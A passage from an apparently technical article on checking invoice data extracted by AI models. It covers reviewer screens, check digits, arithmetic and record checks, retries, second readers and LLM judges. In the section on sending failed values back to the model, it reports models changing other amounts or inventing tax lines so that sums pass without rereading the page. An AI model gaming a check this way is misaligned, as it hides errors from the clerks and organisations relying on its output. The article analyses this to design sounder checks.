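| Amounts consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. The case files average 55 pages, so there is much less to gain on a one-page invoice.

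The table also shows that the students' review lowered the assistant's average error rate only from about 7% to 6%, a difference that Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also overruled some correct recommendations, which cancelled much of the benefit. In other cases they followed a wrong recommendation where students working alone had decided correctly. The study therefore supports giving reviewers cited evidence, but it is weaker support for the idea that a reviewer will remove most of a good system's errors.

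### Designing the review

For extraction, the equivalent of a cited quote is an image of the part of the page the value came from, shown beside the value. Showing this image requires grounding, which means tying each value to its place on the page. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which checkable evidence reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. A note from the model that "the net amount is clearly stated as 1,290.00" can therefore make the clerk more likely to accept a wrong value.

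The image has to include enough of the page for the clerk to see the label "Bill to" beside the name. If it shows only the words "Tern Street Clinic", it will match the extracted seller even though that seller is wrong. A blank field has no location to show, so the screen should offer the whole page instead. Correcting a value should take as little effort as accepting it, given what happened when Beck and colleagues made their workers type. A button that sends a doubtful value to a colleague would be enough. An easy way to undo the last approval would give the clerk the second chance that helped Fleck and Mitroff's participants.

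For the fields that matter most, such as bank details, the screen can hide the extracted value until the clerk has typed in what the page says. With this blind re-entry, the clerk has to read the page instead of comparing two values, and doesn't see the machine's suggestion while it could mislead them. The experiment by Barchard and colleagues suggests that when the two values differ, the screen should prompt someone to check which one matches the page. This should preferably be a second person, because the clerk may simply make the values agree.

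An organisation can also measure its reviewers by planting known errors in their work, which Evans and colleagues propose as a routine audit for radiologists. Suppose a company plants 200 wrong values among 20,000 real ones and the clerks catch 150, or 75%. If they also catch 90 genuine errors, there were probably about 90 / 0.75 = 120 genuine errors in total, of which they missed 30. Sampling error in the 75% alone means the number missed could be anywhere from about 21 to 40. The company must replace the planted errors with the original values before it makes any payments.

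Planting errors may also change how people work, but it does not clearly make them better at telling correct values from errors. Chen and Howe had volunteers look for simulated tumours that appeared in 4% of images, then raised the rate to 44% by adding images with known targets. This led to more hits but also more false alarms than having two people read each image, and they advised against a clinical trial. The tradeoff is more attractive for invoices, where a false alarm usually requires only a second look at the page.

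The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe describe an earlier baggage-screening experiment in which frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns, but frequent tools did help them find a rare tool. Similarly, a clerk who gets used to catching altered amounts may still miss a wrong seller. Planted errors that are easy to see, such as a letter in the middle of an amount, would make the 75% catch rate too high and the estimate of escaped errors too low. It is better to plant errors based on the system's own past mistakes, including those found only after payment.

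## Checks built on redundancy in the document and in other records

Software can check an extracted value against other information that has to agree with it, such as the other amounts on the invoice or the clinic's list of suppliers. These checks remain equally thorough however many invoices the software processes.

The principle comes from coding theory, which was developed for sending messages over noisy lines. A receiver can detect an error only if it receives a message the sender could not have sent, so permitted messages must be a small part of all possible messages. If a share f of the possible values is permitted, a wrong value picked at random passes with probability f. Misreadings often change a single digit rather than producing a random value. A code catches all single-digit errors if any two permitted values differ in at least two digits.

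A format check on the five-digit account reference accepts all 100,000 possible values, so passing it is little evidence that the extracted value is correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models whose output matched the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17 to 31% of the values wrong.

### Check digits

Suppose Calder Paper gives each customer a three-digit number and adds two check digits, chosen so that the whole reference leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The clinic's number is 794. To find its check digits, Calder Paper appends two zeros and divides:

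79400 = 818 × 97 + 54.

It then subtracts the remainder from 98, which gives 44. The full reference is 79444, and 79444 = 819 × 97 + 1.

The model returned 79144, which leaves a remainder of 89, so the software rejects it. Swapping the first two digits of the correct reference gives 97444, which leaves 56 and also fails.

The scheme catches every error of these two kinds, in a reference of any length. Suppose a system misreads one digit, and the wrong digit differs from the right one by d, which is between 1 and 9 in size. If the digit is i places from the right-hand end, counting from zero, the number changes by

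d × 10^i.

The remainder stays the same only if 97 divides this change. But 97 is prime, so it would have to divide either d or 10, and it divides neither.

Now suppose the system swaps two neighbouring digits, a and b, with b in place i. The number changes by

(10a + b) × 10^i − (10b + a) × 10^i = 9 × (a − b) × 10^i.

Again, 97 does not divide 9, 10 or any difference between two unequal digits, so the remainder must change.

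Other errors can pass the check. Of the 100,000 five-digit strings, 1,031, or about 1 in 97, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. A system that misread 79444 as 79541 would therefore pass, because both numbers leave that remainder. International bank account numbers use the same arithmetic, after moving the first four characters to the end and converting letters to numbers. Payment cards have only one check digit, so about one random string in ten passes. Their check also misses a swap of a neighbouring 0 and 9.

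A failed check doesn't reveal the correct value. Changing one digit of 79144 can produce two references that pass, 79444 and 89144, and the arithmetic can't determine which is correct.

Check digits also can't detect a valid value in the wrong field. An invoice paid by direct debit may show the buyer's bank account as well as the seller's. If the system returns the clinic's account number as Calder Paper's, the number passes the check because the system correctly copied a real account number.

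### Arithmetic

Most fields have no check digits, but the net amount and tax on an invoice should add up to the total. The model returned a net amount of 1,290.00, which plus the tax of 248 is 1,538, not the printed total of 1,488. If only one of the three amounts is wrong, they never add up, but the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong.

A second relation can show which amount is wrong. If the tax rate is 20%, the tax on 1,290 would be 258, not 248. The tax and the gross total both imply a net amount of 1,240, so the extracted net amount of 1,290 is probably wrong. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to the budget of the Indian state of Karnataka, where amounts add up at several levels and recur in different tables. Failed sums could be traced to particular pages and rows.

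Other documents have their own equations. Lonkar gives one for bank statements, in which each balance equals the previous balance plus credits, minus debits, plus any adjustments. In Lonkar's invented statement, reading a payroll debit of 480,000 as a credit would make the next calculated balance 960,000 too high. Some documents also state an amount twice. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a shipping document on which GLM-OCR changed a total of $426,370.00 to $420,370.00 but copied the amount in words correctly, so comparing the two would have exposed the error.

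Arithmetic has several blind spots:

- It doesn't cover the invoice date or the seller, which are not part of any sum.
- If the model swaps the net amount and the tax, they still add up to 1,488. Only the tax rate reveals the swap.
- If the model leaves the tax blank, there is no sum to check. Software that ignores equations with missing values will then pass the invoice.
- Software usually allows for rounding. With a tolerance of 0.5%, a net amount of 1,247.00 would pass, because the sum is only 7.00 too high.

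A correct reading can also fail a check. If the supplier, Calder Paper, had misprinted its gross total as 1,478.00, the figures would not add up even if the system had read them correctly. Lonkar therefore recommends recording source errors separately from extraction errors.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic. In *LAVA*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a checking system on about 1,000 mortgage documents at the Canadian bank BMO. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote a formula for each arithmetic rule, and a separate program calculated the result. On the harder arithmetic rules, 7% of the system's answers were wrong, compared with 56% when the model did the arithmetic itself.

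Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, provide figures on how many errors such checks catch. They trained a small language model to extract up to 53 kinds of field from two collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE. They then rejected any receipt with a value that did not appear word for word in the OCR text, or with amounts that did not add up. Their percentages imply the following results:

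| Out of 100 receipts | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| All fields right, passed | 71 | 12 |
| All fields right, rejected | 3 | 5 |
| At least one error, passed | 14 | 35 |
| At least one error, rejected | 12 | 48 |

The checks caught 46% of the faulty receipts in CORD and 58% in SROIE. Among the receipts that passed, 16% in CORD and 75% in SROIE still had an error. The model was weak by current standards, and a receipt counted as faulty if even one item name was wrong, an error that checking sums cannot reveal. A better model would leave far fewer errors among the receipts that pass, but the checks would not necessarily catch a larger share of its errors.

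### Records outside the document

Checking against the clinic's own records can be much stricter than checking against the invoice. The clinic has only one account with Calder Paper, so only one of the 100,000 possible references matches its records. Tern Street Clinic is not on its supplier list, so checking the list catches the wrong seller. If the clinic ordered paper for 1,240.00, checking the purchase order also catches the wrong net amount.

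These comparisons must use amounts that should match. Lonkar gives the example of a remittance advice, the note a customer sends with a payment. The customer deducts 500 from an invoice for 24,780 and pays 24,280. The invoice total should match the gross amount on the note, and comparing it with the amount paid would raise a false alarm. Part deliveries and price changes cause similar false alarms in comparisons with purchase orders.

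Comparing dates with other records also misses many errors. If the clinic ordered the paper on 1 June and received the invoice on 10 June, any invoice date from 1 to 10 June is possible, including the wrong date of 8 June. A new supplier has no history to compare with, and a supplier that has changed its bank account will fail the comparison even when the extracted value is correct. The software should therefore flag a mismatch and leave the extracted value unchanged. If it replaced the value with the one on file, the clinic would never notice that it had received another customer's bill.

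Database researchers have worked on the same problem for tables that already contain errors. One kind of tool applies hand-written rules, such as that a due date cannot precede an invoice date. Another flags outliers, values far from the others in their column. A third uses dependencies between columns. If every row for Calder Paper should have the same account reference, the tool can flag a single row with 79144 among forty with 79444. Other tools detect duplicate records or text that breaks the usual pattern.

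Abedjan, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Data Errors*, ran tools of these kinds on five real datasets with known errors. Each tool missed many of the errors, and even a carefully ordered combination missed too many. Outlier detection in particular misses plausible errors, such as an incorrect net amount of 1,290 from a supplier whose bills are usually between 1,150 and 1,350.

Checks that use dependencies between columns can fail in a worse way, by flagging a correct row. If the model misreads the clinic's reference as 79144 every month, most of the clinic's rows will contain that number, and the tool will flag the row where the model reads the reference correctly. The records used for comparison therefore need to come from somewhere other than the system's own unreviewed output.

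### Finding the value on the page

The simplest way to ground a value, or tie it to its place on the page, is to run a separate OCR engine and search its text for the value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, describes the usual steps. The software first looks for an exact match. If there is none, it looks for similar text and measures the similarity. It also searches near labels such as "Total:" to see whether the value belongs to the right field. It then combines these results with format and range checks into a score.

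The similarity step is risky for amounts. The strings 1,290.00 and 1,240.00 share seven of eight characters, so they are 87.5% similar. A cut-off of 85%, which might be reasonable for company names, would accept the wrong amount. Amounts and references need an exact match after the software has removed harmless formatting differences.

Those differences cause false alarms too. If the page has "3 June 2026" and the system returns 2026-06-03, a plain search finds nothing. In P M and colleagues' test on business documents, OCR matching failed to find 688 of 1,263 values in one column of currencies, because the extraction model had rewritten them in a standard form. Storing the text as printed alongside the standard form avoids this. OCR mistakes also make correct values fail the check. In Hemmer and colleagues' test on SROIE, requiring an exact match rejected 39 of every 100 receipts, about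 five of which had no errors.

An exact match shows only that the text is somewhere on the page, so the wrong seller passes the check. Its position reveals the error, because it is next to "Bill to", where Calder Paper's invoices always have the buyer. Position is less helpful on a first invoice from a new supplier. Short values, such as a quantity of 2, may match in a dozen places by chance.

Some systems return an evidence region, a box around the part of the page that supports the value. The small model that P M and colleagues trained to locate values draws such boxes. On documents like those it was trained on, it found the right region for 85% of fields, compared with 57% for OCR matching. On the unfamiliar shareholder notices, it found 59%, compared with 69% for OCR matching. Values on the notices appear exactly as the extraction model returns them, which is ideal for a text search.

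A box also makes it possible to check the extracted value against the text inside it. P M and colleagues ran OCR on that text, compared the result with the value, and counted how many places on the page contained the value. Adding these two measurements to the model's token probabilities raised the AUROC for predicting whether the value was right from 0.793 to 0.906. With an untrained model that usually drew the box in the wrong place, the AUROC rose only from 0.730 to 0.773.

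The box is weak evidence that the reading is correct. In the same test, the region was right for 85% of fields but the value was right for 60%, so at least a quarter of all fields had the right region and a wrong value. Some of these values were marked wrong because the scoring was strict about wording. But a system can easily find the net amount on the Calder Paper invoice and still misread its tens digit.

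The table applies all four kinds of check to the errors in the invoice. Its results depend on two assumptions: a smudge makes the 3 in the invoice date look like an 8, so the separate OCR engine misreads it too, and the engine reads everything else correctly.

| Wrong value | Check digits | Arithmetic | The clinic's records | Text and position on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net 1,290.00 | Not applicable | Caught | Caught by the purchase order | Caught, not on the page |
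| Invoice date 8 June 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Passes | Passes |
| Account reference 79144 | Caught | Not applicable | Caught | Caught, not on the page |
| Seller Tern Street Clinic | Not applicable | Not applicable | Caught by the supplier list | Caught by position only |

The misread date passes every check. Without the smudge, comparing the date with the OCR text would have revealed the error, but only because a second system would have read the same digit correctly. Nothing else on the invoice or in the clinic's records determines the day.

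Răduță and colleagues argue that the share of errors that escape several layers of checks is the product of the shares each layer misses. If three checks each missed 20% of errors, only 0.8% would escape. This calculation assumes that the checks miss errors independently of one another. If 10% of all errors are in dates that nothing else constrains, about 10% will escape however many such checks the clinic adds.

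Combining checks that cover different information can still help a great deal. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) reports results from a hackathon entry that decided whether to pay 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused. A small language model alone paid 178 of the 300, and checks in ordinary code alone let through 89. When either could stop a payment, the system paid none of the 300 and held back 7 of the 200 good invoices. In an earlier test, before the team had added some of the checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. That earlier result is the better guide to problems the designers had not anticipated, though these results concern payment decisions rather than misreadings.

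### Sending a failed value back to the model

When a check fails, the system can pass the invoice to a clerk or return it to the model with an error message. Retrying is common. The pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), which extracts data from papers on solar cells, retries up to three times if the output doesn't fit the schema, and adds the earlier errors to each new request.

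Retries work well for format errors. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine models on question-answering tasks with strict output schemas and allowed up to three retries. Of 973 runs, 948 eventually produced valid output at every step. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on all 475 of its first attempts, mainly because it wrapped its output in formatting marks, but retries led to valid output in 451 of those cases. Verma did not measure whether the content was correct.

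Once the model adds a missing bracket, that error is fixed. A wrong amount may still be wrong after the model changes its answer, because the check tests only whether the amounts agree, and the model can make them agree without reading the page again. Suppose the model extracts a net amount of 1,290, tax of 248 and a gross total of 1,488, and is told that net plus tax does not equal gross. It could change the net amount to 1,240, the tax to 198 or the gross total to 1,538. All three changes satisfy the sum, but only the first matches the page. Similarly, a model told that 79144 failed the check-digit test could return 89144, which passes, without rereading the page.

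This changes what a pass is worth. How strongly it supports a value depends on the ratio

P(pass | value right) / P(pass | value wrong).

A random five-digit string has about a 1% chance of passing the check. If the system keeps drawing new strings until one passes, the chance of a pass within ten attempts is about 10%. A model that knows the rule and can calculate could produce a wrong value that passes on its first retry.

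Suppose 40 of 1,000 invoices each have one misread amount, and the sum check fails on all 40. Without retries, a clerk reviews those 40 invoices and no wrong amount gets past the check. With retries, the model might reread the page and correct 30 of them, but change a second amount to make the sum work on the other 10. All 1,000 invoices now pass, so the clerk reviews none, and 10 have two wrong amounts instead of one.

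The evidence that models do this is indirect. *From Recognition to Reasoning* found that models, Gemini 3 Pro in particular, sometimes changed an item's price or invented a tax line so that a receipt added up to its total. This happened without any retry or error message. The paper doesn't count these cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Hemmer and colleagues had the model Pixtral-12B extract each CORD receipt several times, with some randomness, and kept an answer that passed the checks if there was one.

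| Attempts per receipt | Receipts with a passing answer | Of these, every field right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 of 100 | 3 |
| 8 | 76 of 100 | 3 |
| 16 | 83 of 100 | 3 |

Going from 4 to 16 attempts produced 23 more receipts that passed the checks, but no more that were entirely correct. Pixtral was a poor extractor, so almost every receipt had an error. The F1 score of the passing answers hardly changed on CORD, but on SROIE it fell from 45.5% to 41.9%. The model received no information about which check had failed, so the experiment shows the effect of repeated attempts, not of feedback.

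The case for feedback rests on tasks with better checks. Handschuh and colleagues cite a planning study in which returning error messages raised the share of executable plans from about 12% to 82%. That check covered everything that made a plan executable, so any plan that passed would work. An invoice, by contrast, can add up and still be wrong. Handschuh and colleagues list "plausible but wrong" as a failure that can't be detected from the model's reply, and recommend using grounding, a second reader or a person to catch it.

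Retries can also damage correct values. In Verma's study, a model had to write a short identifier for an address and returned "888_7th_avenue", which matched the name but broke a rule that identifiers must begin with a letter. The model could pass only by inventing something, such as a "building" prefix. A retry could likewise lead the model to correct a supplier's misprinted total without flagging the error.

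Telling the model in the prompt that gross equals net plus tax, as Jin and colleagues do, creates the same incentive. The rule may help the model choose the right amounts, but it makes a matching sum weaker evidence that the amounts are correct.

A safer retry is to have the model reread the amounts from an enlarged image, without mentioning the sum or the earlier answer. The system should keep both answers and send any changed value through a check that the model has not been told about. In this example, a search of the OCR text would find 1,240.00, but not 198.00 or 1,538.00. Shu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model rewrite only the formula, and not the extracted values, when their system detects a mistake in a calculation.

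## Second readings, and how independent they are

On the Calder Paper invoice, the misread date of 8 June passed every check. Suppose a second reader works from the page without seeing the first answer and returns 3 June. The two dates differ, so a clerk knows to check the page. Comparing two readings lets software detect plausible errors, even in fields with no check digits, sums or records to check them against. The comparison misses an error only if both readers return the same wrong value.

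### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each of two readers gets 2% of values wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% × 2% = 0.04% of values. If the second reader repeats 40% of the first reader's errors, both give the same wrong value for 2% × 40% = 0.8% of values, which is twenty times as many. The table assumes that whenever both readers are wrong, they return the same value.

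| Out of 10,000 values | Independent errors | 40% of wrong values repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,604 | 9,680 |
| Readers disagree | 392 | 240 |
| Both wrong, with the same value | 4 | 80 |
| Share wrong among agreed values | 0.04% | 0.8% |

The readers agree more often in the right-hand column (97.6% of values against 96.1%), but only because they share more errors. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy.

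Readers can share errors without influencing each other at all, simply because some pages are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a reader gets a particular value wrong, and e its average over all values. If two readers find the same values hard but otherwise err independently, then

P(both wrong) = average of θ² = e² + variance of θ.

In the earlier mix, 9,500 values come from clean scans, with 1% wrong, and 500 come from phone photos, with 21% wrong, so the average error rate is 2%. Even if two readers with these error rates err independently on each page, both are wrong on about 23 values, 22 of them from the photos. That is 0.23% of all values, rather than the 0.04% (4 values) that multiplying the two averages would give.

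### Double entry by people

Clinical researchers have long used two readings to get paper forms into a database. In their version of double entry, two people type in the same form independently and a third resolves any differences. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

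| Method | Share of values wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding values in medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

Double entry had an error rate of 0.14%, about half the 0.29% for single entry. If two typists each got 0.29% of values wrong independently, both would be wrong on fewer than one value in 100,000. But the pooled rates come from different studies, which counted errors in different ways and mostly had no comparison group. Some of the remaining errors may also come from someone resolving a difference between the two entries wrongly, so the 0.14% can't be read as the rate of shared mistakes.

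Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, entered the same questionnaires by several methods. Among 21,608 tick-box fields, single entry left eight errors and double entry left one. Software that recognised the ticks, with a person deciding the unclear cases, also left one. The eightfold improvement is much better than the pooled rates suggest. However, it is based on a single remaining error, and the true error rate for double entry could be more than five times the observed rate.

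The largest number in the table matters more for document extraction, because an extraction system also has to find the value. People who had to find values in medical records made over twenty times as many errors as people who typed from a structured form. When two readers have to find a value, they can easily choose the same wrong one.

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of many published trials, extract the data by hand. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only one study that compared two independent extractors with one extractor whose work a second person verified. It covered 30 trials. Independent extraction had a significantly lower error rate, by 21.7%, though the review calls this figure a risk difference in one place and a relative difference in another.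 Independent extraction also took 49 minutes longer on average. The choice of method hardly changed the combined results of the six meta-analyses.

Mathes and colleagues doubt that two people need to extract everything, and suggest reserving double extraction for the data that determine a review's conclusions. This makes sense for a meta-analysis, where one wrong number is averaged with many others. The case for a second reading is stronger for a bank account number, because nothing averages out an error there, and weaker for an invoice field that nobody uses.

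### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have applied the same idea in N-version programming, where several people or teams each write a program from the same specification and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

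The method's promised reliability depended on programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct outputs.

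Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true at limited numerical precision. Separating the programmers did not prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

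Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the task was too small and the programming process too casual. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had collected the same type of data and reached the same conclusion. The reply is convincing on this point, because the UCLA group had published no figures on how often its programs failed together.

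Extra versions still helped a great deal. By the reply's figures, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one per million. The mistake was promising the reliability of independent programs without measuring it.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability such software needs. Extraction errors are far more common than failures in life-critical software, so a company can count how often its two readers make the same one.

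### When language models share a wrong answer

Different language models learn from much of the same text, so they may also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice questions:

| | 71 models, four options | 349 models, mostly ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
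| Expected from random choice | 33% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. With other measured traits held constant, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Upgrading both readers may therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the proportion they share.

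The 60% is not comparable with the 40% in the calculation above, because it covers only cases in which both models are already wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates these two parts of the problem. For a pair of readers, the share of wrong values that get repeated is

P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same value | both wrong).

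If the second reader is wrong on two-thirds of the values that the first gets wrong, and returns the same wrong value in 60% of those cases, it repeats 40% of the first reader's errors.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the second factor, since they give every model the same plausible wrong options. An invoice has no such list, but it does contain other amounts, dates and company names that fit the field, so two models could easily both return Tern Street Clinic as the seller. They are less likely to misread the same clear digit in the same way, but if the digit is blurred and they have similar language priors, both may return 1,290.00.

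*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so flagging every disagreement would have let a wrong answer through on at most 1.6%, although it would also have flagged many questions that most models got right. In extraction, it is safer to send disagreements to a person than to settle them by vote, because a vote discards the answer of a lone model that disagrees, even when that model is right.

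Overlap also depends on the task. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the answer patterns of five models on 500 everyday calculations correlated at about 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Neither study involved reading documents.

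### Two models on the same documents

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract the same 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. The models received identical instructions and did not see each other's output. A surgeon in training graded the answers against values that two medical students had extracted and reconciled. An answer counted as partly right if, for example, it gave the correct average but left out the range.

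| | Gemini right | Gemini partly right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT right | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT partly right | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT wrong | 9 | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 21. If those errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on only one or two fields (25 × 21 / 384 = 1.4). They overlapped on 15, about eleven times as many. The sample is small, and six of the 15 came from a single paper, but the difference is too large to ignore.

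The study does not report how often the two wrong answers matched, so comparing the models could have caught anywhere from none to all of the 15. It does report that the models gave the same response on 342 fields where both were right or both were partly right. Both were fully right on 315 of these, so about 27 of the shared responses must have been incomplete in the same way, and a comparison would have passed them all.

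Vivekanantha and colleagues stress that at least one model was fully right on 365 fields (95.1%), but their breakdown adds up to 339 (88.3%). Either figure is what a referee could achieve by always picking the better answer. To decide which values are safe to use without review, a user needs the error rate among the values on which the models agree.

An earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer to that. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) reports that requiring GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus to agree cut invented values from about 2.5% to 0.25%, but that 6% of the agreed answers were still wrong. Perhaps inventions fell so much because two models seldom invent the same thing. Both models are now old, and newer ones should do better.

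A second model costs very little. Vivekanantha and colleagues paid $3.22 for both models to read all eight papers, and Gemini's share was $1.25. The main objection to double extraction by people was the extra 49 minutes of work. Using software largely removes that objection, though a clerk still has to spend time on disagreements.

### Asking a model to judge the answer

Many systems instead show the second model the page together with the finished output and ask whether the output is correct. A model used this way is called a judge, and its task resembles visual checking. Unlike a second reader, it can accept 1,290.00 without finding the net amount itself.

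*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) tested judges on text documents such as insurance claims and financial news. Judges that gave one verdict on the whole output systematically missed errors in certain fields. Asking for a score for every field in a single call made the judge check each one, but a separate call for each field was better at ranking correct values above wrong ones. On one test set with 56 possible fields, GPT-5 extracted 97.9% of fields correctly but only 46% of documents without an error, so a judge of the whole document often has to find one or two errors among dozens of correct entries.

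Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, and the paper presents its method, CONSTRUCT. It makes five calls to a judge with differently worded instructions, some about single fields and some about the whole output, and averages the results. To turn n field scores into a document score, it uses the harmonic mean:

n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ).

If seven of the invoice's eight fields score 0.95 and the eighth scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.84 but the harmonic mean is 0.29, so one doubtful field is enough to mark the document as doubtful. CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than the simpler judges on every test set. Further calls to the same model improved its AUROC by less than 1%, as one would expect if the calls miss mostly the same errors. The documents were already text, so the tests did not cover misread digits.

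LLM judges are worse at detecting missing information than added or altered information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of accurate medical consultation notes, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of a judge scored each note against the transcript. They ranked the flawed copy below the accurate note in 79 to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one was missing (chance is 50%). Averaging eight verdicts rather than using one made little difference, and a judge from another model family showed the same gap.

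The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, one prompt of this kind flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the gap between omissions and other errors may be specific to models.

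An extraction schema already provides part of this remedy. If the due date is blank, the judge can be asked whether the page has a due date. But a schema has no separate field for the fortieth row of a table, so if the extraction model drops that row, the judge has no blank field to check. A second reader may return forty rows where the first returned thirty-nine, and comparing the counts reveals the omission.

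Some companies also use a stronger model's answers as ground truth to estimate their error rate. Kim and colleagues found that this makes less accurate models look better than they are, especially models from the stronger model's developer, because errors the two models share count as correct. The estimate therefore misses the same errors that a comparison of the two models would miss.

### Choosing the second reader

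A good second reader has as little as possible in common with the first. The order in this table is partly an inference, because none of these studies tried all five options on the same documents.

| Second reader | What it shares with the first model | Likely independence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | Everything except the random choice of tokens | Very low |
| Same model, another prompt | The image, the training and the language prior | Low |
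| Model from another family | The image, the schema and much of the training text | Moderate |
| Traditional OCR | The image | High for misreadings |
| Person who has not seen the answer | The page and the field definitions | Highest |

Running the same model again catches only errors that vary between runs, as the work on self-consistency showed. A new prompt can at least change how the model searches the page, as the two prompts in the ExtractConf study did.

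Traditional OCR relies less than a vision-language model on expectations about what the text should be. If the model silently corrects a misprinted total of 1,478.00 to 1,488.00, an OCR engine will probably return the printed figure, and the mismatch will reveal the change. But OCR on its own does not identify which company is the seller. If the clinic adds a language model to assign the OCR text to fields, that model may confuse buyer and seller just as the first one did.

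A person who reads the page without seeing the extracted value has different weaknesses, such as typing slips and fatigue, and costs far more per value.

All five options can share a bad input. If a smudge makes the 3 in the date look like an 8, a person and two models may all return 8 June. If a faulty scanner has replaced a 6 with a crisp 8, as Kriesel's did, every reader of that file will return the wrong digit, and only checking the paper original can reveal the error. A new scan or a sharper image can therefore add more independence than another model. The schema is also a shared input. If a field is labelled "company name" without specifying which company, two careful readers can both return the buyer.

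Independence also has to be weighed against accuracy. Suppose the first model gets 200 of 10,000 values wrong. A second model that also gets 200 wrong, and repeats 80 of the first model's errors, produces about 240 disagreements and exposes 120 of the first model's errors. An OCR-based reader that gets 1,000 values wrong but repeats only 10 of those errors exposes 190, but produces nearly 1,200 disagreements. Finding the extra 70 errors takes more than 900 additional reviews, which may be worthwhile for bank details but wasteful for delivery notes.

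A company can measure the overlap on its own documents by collecting the first model's known errors and counting how many the second reader repeats exactly. If it repeats 30 out of 200, the overlap is 15%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. If the first model gets 2% of values wrong, the company needs to check about 10,000 values against correct answers to find 200 errors. The result applies only while both readers and the mix of documents stay the same.

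## Approving values automatically under an error limit

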